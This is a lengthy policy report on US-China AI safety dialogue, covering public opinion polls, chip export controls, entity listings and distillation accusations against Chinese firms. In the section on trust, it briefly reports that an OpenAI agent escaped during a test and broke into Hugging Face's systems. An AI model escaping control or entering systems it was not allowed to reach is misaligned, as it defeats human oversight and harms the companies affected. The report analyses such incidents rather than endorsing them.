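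Officially, China remained willing to cooperate. Xi offered to work with Biden's successor, and Fu had said in July that China looked forward to "intensifying our cooperation" on AI. American diplomats tended to discount such offers. Drexel reported in 2023 that they commonly complained that whenever they tried to treat a shared problem such as climate or space debris separately, China tied it to its wider contest with the United States. That was true, but a Chinese diplomat could also truthfully reply that the Americans had separated the issues to suit themselves, by refusing to discuss their own restrictions.

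When reporters asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." Trump took office in January 2025 and that month revoked Biden's main order on AI safety and made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. DeepSeek's release of a strong model the same month added to the sense of a race. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could paralyse AI. By April, according to Camp and Bachman, the new administration had not said whether it wanted to continue the talks.

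The dispute over technology therefore explains why no second round of talks soon followed Geneva, while Trump's priorities better explain the lack of talks in 2025. The two countries did not have to settle that dispute before talking again. When Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, expected AI policy and chip sales to feature prominently. After a trade summit that year, Trump told reporters that the two countries had talked about working together on AI guardrails, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. They had still not settled their dispute over chips.

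## Public distrust in the two countries

Most Americans have an unfavourable opinion of China, and most people in China regard the United States as a threat. But many of the same people want their governments to cooperate, and several of the dialogues began when American opinion of China was at its worst, so public distrust may not explain the lack of cooperation on AI.

### American views of China

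Gallup has asked Americans for their opinion of China since 1979. The share with a favourable opinion fell from 53% in 2018 to 15% in February 2023, then rose to 34% by February 2026, when 61% had an unfavourable opinion.

Pew Research Center, another American pollster, found a similar recovery from a similar low. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports that 27% viewed China favourably and 71% unfavourably in a survey of 3,507 adults from 23 to 29 March 2026. In 2023 only 14% had viewed it favourably. The gap between the two pollsters in 2026 may come partly from their methods, since Gallup interviews people by telephone and Pew mostly surveys them online. When Pew used both methods in spring 2020, 27% were favourable by telephone but only 19% on its online panel.

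People can have a low opinion of a country without being hostile to it. Pew Research Center (2026) also asked 8,512 adults in January 2026 whether they think of China as a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. Sixty percent said competitor, 28% said enemy, down from 42% in 2024, and 10% said partner. Competitors can cooperate on safety, as airlines do when they share information about faults in an aircraft they all fly.

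The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, asks Americans to choose between "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China and actively limiting the growth of China's power. In its survey of 10 to 21 July 2026, 57% chose cooperation and 40% chose limits, according to *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026). The sample was 2,156 adults, according to *57%美国民众支持对华友好合作* (央广网, 2026), a Chinese state radio report. Two years earlier, only 40% of Americans had chosen cooperation. The remaining opposition is concentrated among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 63% of whom wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation.

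Americans also distinguish between China's government and its people. The Chicago Council and Brookings surveyed 1,022 adults from 25 September to 5 October 2026 (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2026, *Survey of American Public Opinion on China*). Respondents across party lines viewed the Chinese Communist Party and government negatively but the Chinese people favourably (EconoTimes, *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*). Respondents in both parties also considered it very important to avoid a military conflict. But most Democrats wanted cooperation on shared problems such as arms control, while Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China.

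### Chinese views of the United States

The Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University survey Chinese opinion twice a year. In the Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), the share of respondents who saw the United States as a threat to China's national security rose from 61% in July and August 2025 to 73% in the following survey, which ended on 1 January 2026. The average rating of their feelings about the United States, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 37 to 34. Their main worry was Taiwan, which 83% named among the most important threats.

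The increase is somewhat uncertain because the first survey was a preliminary one of 1,428 people and the second had 2,506. Trump and Xi met in South Korea three days after the second survey began, but their meeting produced no visible improvement. The Carter Center nevertheless concludes that the Chinese public sees the United States as a threat "with which it can potentially cooperate".

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center surveyed 1,002 people in China from 25 April to 16 June 2025. The Council's *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 17% considered the United States a friend of China and 83% did not. Respondents wanted Beijing to use both cooperation and containment towards Washington. NORC, the research organisation that ran the survey, also asked what had contributed most to China's economic outlook. The most common answer,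 at 21%, was American economic restrictions, ahead of youth unemployment and property debt. Chinese diplomats who complain about these restrictions in talks on AI are therefore raising a concern that part of the public shares.

Tsinghua's CISS has conducted its own annual survey since 2023. In its *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, respondents believed that the United States was trying to contain China's development, but they supported economic and trade cooperation with it. A year earlier, CISS found that negative attitudes were directed at the American government, not at ordinary Americans. Both publics thus seem to distinguish between the other country's government and its people.

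These surveys deal with foreign policy in general. A respondent who wants to sell more goods to Americans may have no opinion about whether the two governments should warn each other of AI accidents.

### The limits of polling in China

Chinese authorities often restrict or ban polling, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). Foreign organisations must work through licensed local firms, and The Star notes that the Carter Center's team took care not to elicit certain responses. Pollsters who want to keep working in China have good reason to leave out sensitive questions.

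Chinese respondents may also give the answer that seems safe. Surveys may exaggerate their distrust of the United States because it is risky to criticise the Chinese government to a stranger but not the American one, particularly when Chinese officials are attacking Washington. Surveys could now exaggerate support for a dialogue on AI, because Xi has endorsed one and respondents know the approved answer. An American negotiator would therefore learn very little from a survey showing 90% in favour.

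The Carter Center's latest published figures also predate Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, so they cannot show whether the visit or the agreement to talk about AI changed public opinion.

American polls have weaknesses too, but the US has many pollsters, and they can ask whatever they like. If one group words a question to get the answer it wants, a rival can word it differently.

### What Americans think of talks about AI

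In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made an arms race worse. In a separate question, they asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages. Respondents could agree with both.

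Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on five issues: cyberattacks, surveillance, autonomous weapons, support for workers who lose their jobs to automation, and making AI safe and aligned with human values. Respondents thought cooperation was most likely on safe AI and least likely on surveillance. Their guess about surveillance was sensible, since the two governments are far apart on it.

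Few pollsters have since asked directly about talks with China on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, asked Republican voters about them shortly before Trump's executive order of June 2026. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reports that 77% supported Trump directly negotiating AI rules with China. Mentioning Trump probably raised the figure. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, which didn't name the president in its question, only 23% of Republicans called it very important to work with China on issues of common concern. The 77% is therefore better evidence that Trump can negotiate without losing his voters than that those voters are keen on cooperation.

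Other pollsters asked Americans how they weigh safety against competition with China:

- In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 43% said it was extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Three times as many people thought China was ahead (36%) as thought the United States was (12%).
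- Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll published in October. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.
- In April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules for AI even at the risk of losing America's lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
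- In September 2026 a Politico poll found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports.

The last two results seem to conflict because the questions were different. "Stricter rules" sounds harmless and may involve little sacrifice, whereas agreeing to "slow down" means directly accepting a loss. Support for safety appears to be broad but weaker when the sacrifice is obvious.

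Americans also want to keep their technology away from China. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the survey, found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries. Coordinating AI standards with allies was supported by 55% of respondents and opposed by 26%, but the survey did not include a question about coordinating them with China.

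People can want both cooperation and restrictions. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* reports a survey of 2,148 adults from 18 to 30 July 2025, in which 53% favoured friendly cooperation with China and 68% supported banning American companies from selling it sensitive high-tech products. These figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of respondents held both views. They would presumably support officials sharing information about AI accidents but oppose giving China advanced chips in exchange.

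The public therefore doesn't seem to oppose safety talks themselves, though it distrusts the other country's government. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that half of Americans call AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next decade. Kafura found that a smaller share, 41%, say this of China's territorial ambitions.

Americans may care more about AI misuse than accidents. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on a September poll in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. If so, Bessent's early emphasis on terrorists and criminals matches voters' concerns better than scientists' older warnings about loss of control.

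### How public distrust could reach the experts

Dialogue with China on AI has not followed American public opinion. In 2023, American opinion of China was at its lowest in Gallup's records, yet Western AI companies met Chinese experts in Geneva, scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Biden and Xi agreed to government talks. In 2025, opinion was improving, but the governments held no AI talks. General hostility to China therefore doesn't stop every dialogue, though it could still do damage in less obvious ways.

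Public distrust could hinder cooperation on AI safety through Congress. *China hawks are losing the public opinion battle*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, argues that politicians in both parties are more confrontational than their voters. It cites a survey in which only 3% of Americans worried about competition with China in their daily lives, and the polls do show that the public is less hostile than it was in 2023. Members of Congress may still respond to a smaller group of voters. Among Republicans aged 50 and over, 55% call China an enemy, compared with 32% of younger Republicans. Older people vote more, so a Republican facing a primary might well avoid defending a meeting with Chinese scientists, but nobody has shown that this pressure has blocked an AI dialogue.

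Public opinion can also follow politicians. Republican support for cooperation with China rose ten points between the Chicago Council's July 2025 and July 2026 surveys, and Trump visited Beijing during that time. Some Republicans probably changed their minds because their president did. Trump went ahead with the dialogue although most MAGA supporters still preferred to limit China's power.

Congress has used funding to stop scientific cooperation. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on joint work with China without special approval. American opinion of China was almost evenly divided that year, with 47% favourable and 50% unfavourable in Gallup's poll, so Congress didn't need an angry public to act. Congress has less control over the Brookings-Tsinghua talks because private foundations paid for them. Public criticism might also make donors nervous, but that is speculation.

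Visas affect experts more directly. According to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), seven in ten Republicans want to limit the number of Chinese students in the United States. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 41% of all Americans wanted this. The government had by then taken a tougher line on visas and research with China, even though most Americans favoured cooperation, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). Its policy was therefore closer to the views of Republican voters than to those of the public as a whole.

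Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the talks, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet directly as a result. Xiao wants them to be able to discuss safety without fearing that this will make future travel harder or cause political, regulatory or reputational trouble for their institutions and companies. Xiao gives no example of a researcher who lost a visa for attending a meeting. The article is good evidence that an experienced organiser considers the fear serious, but it doesn't show how often it comes true. Organisers have adapted by meeting online or in third countries, which Xiao still recommends.

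Suspicion of participants is also hard to trace to the public. Some Chinese members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue prefer to remain unnamed, but they could be worried about their own employers, the American government or strangers on the internet. Many experts are wary themselves, without needing pressure from voters. In December 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 79 former US officials and China specialists. None of them thought China saw the United States as a close partner, according to the center's *Surveying the Experts*.

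In China, state media influence both the public and the experts. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A Chinese scholar who read that warning might reasonably hesitate to praise an American proposal, although there is no direct evidence that anyone hesitated for this reason.

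State media can also prepare the public for cooperation. On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi was due at the White House, 央广网 reported that 57% of Americans wanted friendly cooperation, but did not mention the 40% who wanted to limit China's power. In August the state-run Global Times had quoted a Chinese expert who said that politicians' stories about containing China were losing influence over young Americans (Li (2026), in *Poll shows US youth favor China engagement, reject restrictive policies*). Chinese readers could conclude from such coverage that American politicians were hostile but ordinary Americans were friendly, which would fit what Tsinghua's respondents said in 2024.

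### Whether trust has to come first

Many people on both sides agree that the two governments don't trust each other, but disagree about what to do next. Xiao sets out the dispute most clearly in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). In China's diplomatic tradition, trust is usually a precondition for cooperation, whereas in Western security practice, governments expect to build it gradually through rules and openness. An American may therefore propose an inspection as a first step towards trust, while a Chinese official may see the proposal as a sign of distrust.

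The Chinese view has some logic, because a country that reveals how its AI systems fail gives a rival useful information. If the rival is hostile, that information could do more harm than the cooperation does good, so it makes sense to find out the rival's intentions first. Fudan University commentary on the May 2026 summit also puts general understanding before details. In that commentary, the summit's importance lies in "a shared strategic understanding on bottom lines" and continued dialogue, with no expectation of immediate breakthroughs.

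The Geneva talks of 2024 seem to support this view, since China got no relief from export controls and the talks made no progress. The Carnegie Endowment still thinks Washington should reject any trade of chips for safety promises, so China would probably wait a very long time if it insisted on relief first.

But China did not insist on trust first. In September 2026 Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The United States tightened its chip controls anyway on 16 November, and three days later, according to Bessent, Xi agreed with Trump that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement evidently did not require trust. Defenders of the Chinese view could reply that a statement of principle does not require either side to disclose anything, and that trust will matter when one side asks the other for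 the details of an accident.

The Western approach also has a mixed record. Missile inspections during the Cold War gave the American and Soviet governments some confidence, but the 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking was less successful because every new intrusion gave the victim another reason for suspicion. Rules probably build trust only if each side can see the other obeying them, which is hard to arrange for AI.

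A third view is that narrow cooperation does not require friendship or an elaborate system of rules. Xiao recommends exchanging information about AI failures, discussing misuse and keeping communication lines open for a crisis, "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks trust is unrealistic but "mutual visibility" is possible, with each government knowing what the other fears and how it is responding. The parallel action that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend also fits this view.

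Xiao doesn't hold this view consistently. The September article says progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao hopes small practical steps will rebuild some trust over time, which is close to the Western position. The two statements are compatible if some tasks require more trust than others.

An accident in 2026 shows how far cooperation can go without trust. An OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, reportedly escaped during a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, helped to contain it. Because Z.ai had already published the model, the defenders could run it on their own computers and see whether it helped, without having to trust the Chinese government or wait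 for an agreement between ministries.

This cooperation was very easy because nobody in China had to make a decision during the emergency or reveal anything new. If the agent had broken into a Chinese system instead, an official in Beijing would have had to judge an American explanation without being able to test it by running it on a computer.

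## Export controls, sanctions and accusations of copying

Z.ai's model may have helped to contain the escaped OpenAI agent, but the US government treats the company as a threat. The Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, when it was still called Zhipu AI, and in September 2026 three American security agencies accused it of copying American models. China has responded to such measures with its own restrictions. Most of the two countries' restrictions are not aimed at safety research, but some have made it harder for American and Chinese researchers to meet, publish or test each other's models.

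### Chip controls since October 2022

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of these chips and the equipment for making them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls' long-term aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to computing power for frontier models, which have both military and civilian uses.

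The controls have loosened at times as well as tightened. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for chips that would also have covered the trained parameters of some AI models. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. By November 2026 China could buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own chips.

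Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them over the internet, for example in a data centre in Malaysia. Under the rule of 16 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 750 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because the US government thinks that dealers there may pass chips on to China.

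The Commerce Department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

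These restrictions affect safety research because experiments on large models need the same chips as training them, though they don't stop anyone from holding a meeting or writing a paper. The limit depends on the amount of computing power, whatever the customer uses it for, so a Chinese company that rents chips abroad to test its largest model for deception might exceed it. A university group that studies a small open model will stay far below it.

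The November rule also formally abolished the unused control on model parameters. That removes one legal obstacle to an American company letting Chinese experts test a closed model, but Washington has found other ways to control who gets access. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a "de-facto licensing regime" in which American officials use export controls to decide which models go to the public and which go only to approved users. Even allies have been affected. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, and that some British officials feared American companies were going along with their government's protectionism. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, repeated the story in China's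 Global Times. Chinese testers are very unlikely to get early access if even British testers cannot count on it.

### Blacklisted institutions that work on safety

The Entity List is the American trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export law needs a licence, which the government usually refuses.

Zhipu was one of two organisations on the US entity list that had taken visible steps on safety. In May 2024 it became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit (Geopolitechs). Eight months later, the US government listed it and several subsidiaries (Federal Register, 2025). Zhipu replied that it had its own core technology and that the listing would not substantially affect its business. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) linked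 the decision to the company's closeness to the Chinese government and predicted that the listing would damage international cooperation.

In March 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had released the Beijing AI Principles in 2019, to its Entity List. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the bureau accused the academy of acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation and of developing large models and chips "for defense purposes". The notice does not name a project or a weapon. According to *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), the academy called the decision unjustified, described itself as a non-profit that publishes its research, and said it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety.

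Both accounts could be true. An institute can do both sincere safety research and military work, and American AI companies also work for the Pentagon. But a Chinese laboratory director could easily conclude from the two cases that joining safety dialogues does not improve an institution's standing with the US government.

A listing restricts exports, so an American may still legally meet people from the academy, read its papers or download its models. An American who wanted to send it an unpublished test for dangerous biological knowledge might need a licence, and would probably not get one. The larger danger is that nervous lawyers will read the rules too broadly.

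NeurIPS is one of the main conferences where AI researchers, including those who work on safety, present their papers. In March 2026, the California foundation that runs it announced that it would no longer accept papers from organisations under US sanctions, which ruled out Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. China's main association of scientists and engineers, CAST, called a boycott. Within days the organisers apologised and withdrew the policy, Baptista reported for Reuters. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), they had meant to exclude only people on a sanctions list for drug traffickers and terrorists, and blamed poor communication with their lawyers.

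In April, after the apology, CAST still refused to count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese researcher may therefore present a safety paper there but get no credit for it at home, which is a good reason to submit it to a venue with fewer American readers.

### Limits on research, travel and money

Other American restrictions target people more directly. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it believes help China's military acquire civilian technology. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation, but limited it to basic research and left out sensitive fields such as AI. Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has banned some American investments in Chinese AI developers. The rule does not cover gifts, so a charitable foundation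 can still pay for a dialogue, but a Chinese start-up that makes safety tools for large models could find it harder to raise American money.

China also limits contact between researchers. Early in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Both governments have therefore contributed to the problem Xiao Qian complained about, that researchers have fewer chances to meet. A Chinese engineer invited to a workshop in California may need a US visa and, in practice, the Chinese government's approval, and both governments are suspicious of such visits.

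The best-known figures on joint papers predate the chip controls of October 2022. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that American and Chinese researchers wrote about four times as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2010, and more than researchers from any other pair of countries. But the total grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual growth in that period. The chip controls cannot have caused that slowdown. The pandemic, the visa limits of 2020 and American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties are more likely explanations.

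These figures cover all AI research, so they don't show whether joint research on safety grew or shrank. Joint safety papers are presumably such a small share of the total that their number could have doubled or fallen to zero without visibly changing it.

### What the Americans alleged about distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need access to the strong model's files. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

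The accusations grew over the course of 2026:

- On 23 February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.
- On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill to identify the companies responsible and authorise sanctions on them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains.
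- On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, TechRadar reported.
- In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign against it, in a letter described by Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.
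- On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory.
- On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), is the most detailed of these documents. It lists which American models each company used and how the company hid the traffic. American AI companies don't officially serve customers in China, so the Chinese developers allegedly went through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers abroad, using software that switched routes when an American company blocked one. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies'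 development strategy and say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it took.

The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly stresses that this does not mean the government directed them.

The detail makes the basic charge credible, but outsiders cannot check most of it because the agencies did not publish the underlying records. Some of what they published is careless. They say DeepSeek copied other models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet they include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it copied. R1 came out in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions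 of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

It is also harder to prove that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development than to prove that it happened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures show campaigns against Claude but do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to them. Not every company seems to have relied on distillation. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026).

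### How China answered

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory from The Next Web or other reporters, so the public defence came from officials, scholars and state media. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US government used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

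The fullest reply is Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), published in May, before the advisory. It makes three main arguments. The first is that copying answers cannot explain Chinese progress, because DeepSeek and others invented more efficient model designs that nobody could have learned from a chatbot's replies. The second is that the courts have not clearly decided whether distilling a competitor's model infringes the competitor's rights. The third is that Americans apply a double standard. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by writers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the American coding company Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without at first saying so.

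The point about invention is strong, but it doesn't rule out a good deal of copying. The Cursor comparison is a weaker defence, because Moonshot had published Kimi for others to build on, whereas Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude and says that they used fake accounts to do it. Cursor's use of Kimi does show that American companies find Chinese models good enough to build on, which counts against the view that those models are mere copies.

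The lawsuit over books is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it doesn't determine whether the Chinese companies broke the rules. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists and publishers over their own training data.

### What the copying dispute does to safety work

Anthropic argues that distillation is itself a safety problem. It says copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a model trained on Claude's answers about biology might answer questions that Claude would refuse. This is plausible, because a developer who wants a model's abilities has little reason to copy its refusals. But the developer can add its own safeguards, so each model has to be tested to show that safeguards are missing. Such evidence is also needed because Anthropic competes with these companies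 and supports tighter chip controls.

The response to distillation is making outside testing harder. The three agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers when they suspect a user of distilling. Someone testing a model for dangerous behaviour may look like a distiller, because both send thousands of odd questions and ask the model to explain its reasoning. MacCarthy notes that Chinese researchers generally have to use American models through overseas resellers. This makes them look even more suspicious. A researcher in Shanghai could spend a month measuring how often Claude deceives its users and never learn that the answers had been altered. The agencies want companies to inform legitimate researchers, but it is hard to see how a company would recognise one who uses a reseller's account.

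The dispute has also changed the work of the Frontier Model Forum, which American companies founded in 2023 for safety research. According to the Fudan article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use the forum to share information about Chinese distillation. Chinese companies may be less willing to show their test results to an association that is looking for evidence against them.

### The dispute over open-weight models

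Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and American businesses use them widely. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal services firm Harvey among the users. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access, according to Chen and Li.

American officials raise three security concerns about these models. Customers who use a Chinese company's online service may have their data end up in China. Customers who run a downloaded copy on their own computers avoid that risk, but the copy could contain hidden flaws. Criminals can also download the model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack others. Bessent has said that hackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

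By July 2026 the Defense Department and other agencies had banned Chinese models from government systems, two House committees were investigating the models, and MacCarthy thought a wider ban was coming. Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let the United States monitor them. They were also moving towards keeping China's most capable models closed, partly because they feared Americans would use them to attack Chinese networks.

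Safety researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking anyone for access. If China closes its best models and the United States bans the rest from American hosting sites, each country will know less about how the other's systems fail. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, so closing the most capable ones may prevent some misuse.

MacCarthy proposes a common test. A neutral body would set standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and approved auditors would check every model before release, wherever it came from. American hosting sites would refuse foreign open models that had not passed. Unlike a ban, this would let Chinese companies answer the charge that their models are unsafe. But it would be difficult to find a body that both governments consider neutral, and a Chinese company would have to let auditors see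 a model before release while American agencies were accusing it of theft.

### Do the controls help safety?

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives American companies time to be careful. A company a year ahead of its rivals can spend three months testing a model and still release it first, while one only two weeks ahead will be tempted to skip the tests. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The controls could also give Washington something to trade, since China wants the chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for further measures that address the link between copying and access to chips. IAPS also published the 2023 guide to safety dialogues, so some people evidently see no conflict between talking to Chinese researchers and limiting Chinese companies.

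The argument about time depends on how large the lead is and how companies use it. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which indicates that people would prefer the best American model's answers to the best Chinese model's only about 55% of the time. That measures which answers people like, not how well a model can hack or do research, so the real lead may be larger. Nobody knows how large it would be without the controls.

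The argument about leverage looks weaker now. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that chip controls were not on the agenda of the September 2026 talks, so China can hardly offer concessions there in exchange for looser controls. The few orders for the H200 also suggest that Beijing wants American chips less than it used to, or at least wants to appear that way.

Critics argue that the controls lead Beijing to see "safety" as another word for containment. The Fudan article, for example, objects to "unilaterally defined 'security red lines'" and warns against using security to exclude competitors. Two years earlier, Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing had used "red lines" for limits they wanted everyone to share. The critics can also point to Zhipu and the Beijing academy, which took part in international safety efforts and were blacklisted anyway.

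But Chinese safety work did not stop after those decisions. Within weeks of Zhipu's listing, two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, according to MLex (2025). Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association the same month, according to the Carnegie Endowment. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument, but not decisively, because signing requires little of a company and the association's founders had been preparing for years.

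Better evidence could come from comparing how China responds to similar proposals from different sponsors. If Beijing rejects a testing standard from Washington but accepts a nearly identical one from Singapore, suspicion of American motives is probably the obstacle. If it rejects both, it may dislike the standard itself. The argument that chip controls give Washington leverage would be stronger if China offered a safety measure in return for chips and then kept to it. To support the argument that the controls buy time for safety testing, researchers would need to find American companies testing for longer when their lead grew. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is the kind of delay they would look for, but it doesn't show that chip controls made it possible.

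The 2026 talks are also some evidence that the two governments can discuss AI while these disputes continue. American agencies published their advisory on 8 September, but the two governments still met in New York on 20 September and announced their AI dialogue on 26 September. The November chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials had used the AI talks to protest against American restrictions. If Greer's account is right, in 2026 they agreed to a dialogue without getting chips onto the agenda. Their ministries made clear in November that they still saw the controls as containment, but they no longer treated that as a reason to stay away from talks.

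## How an AI accident can be mistaken for an attack

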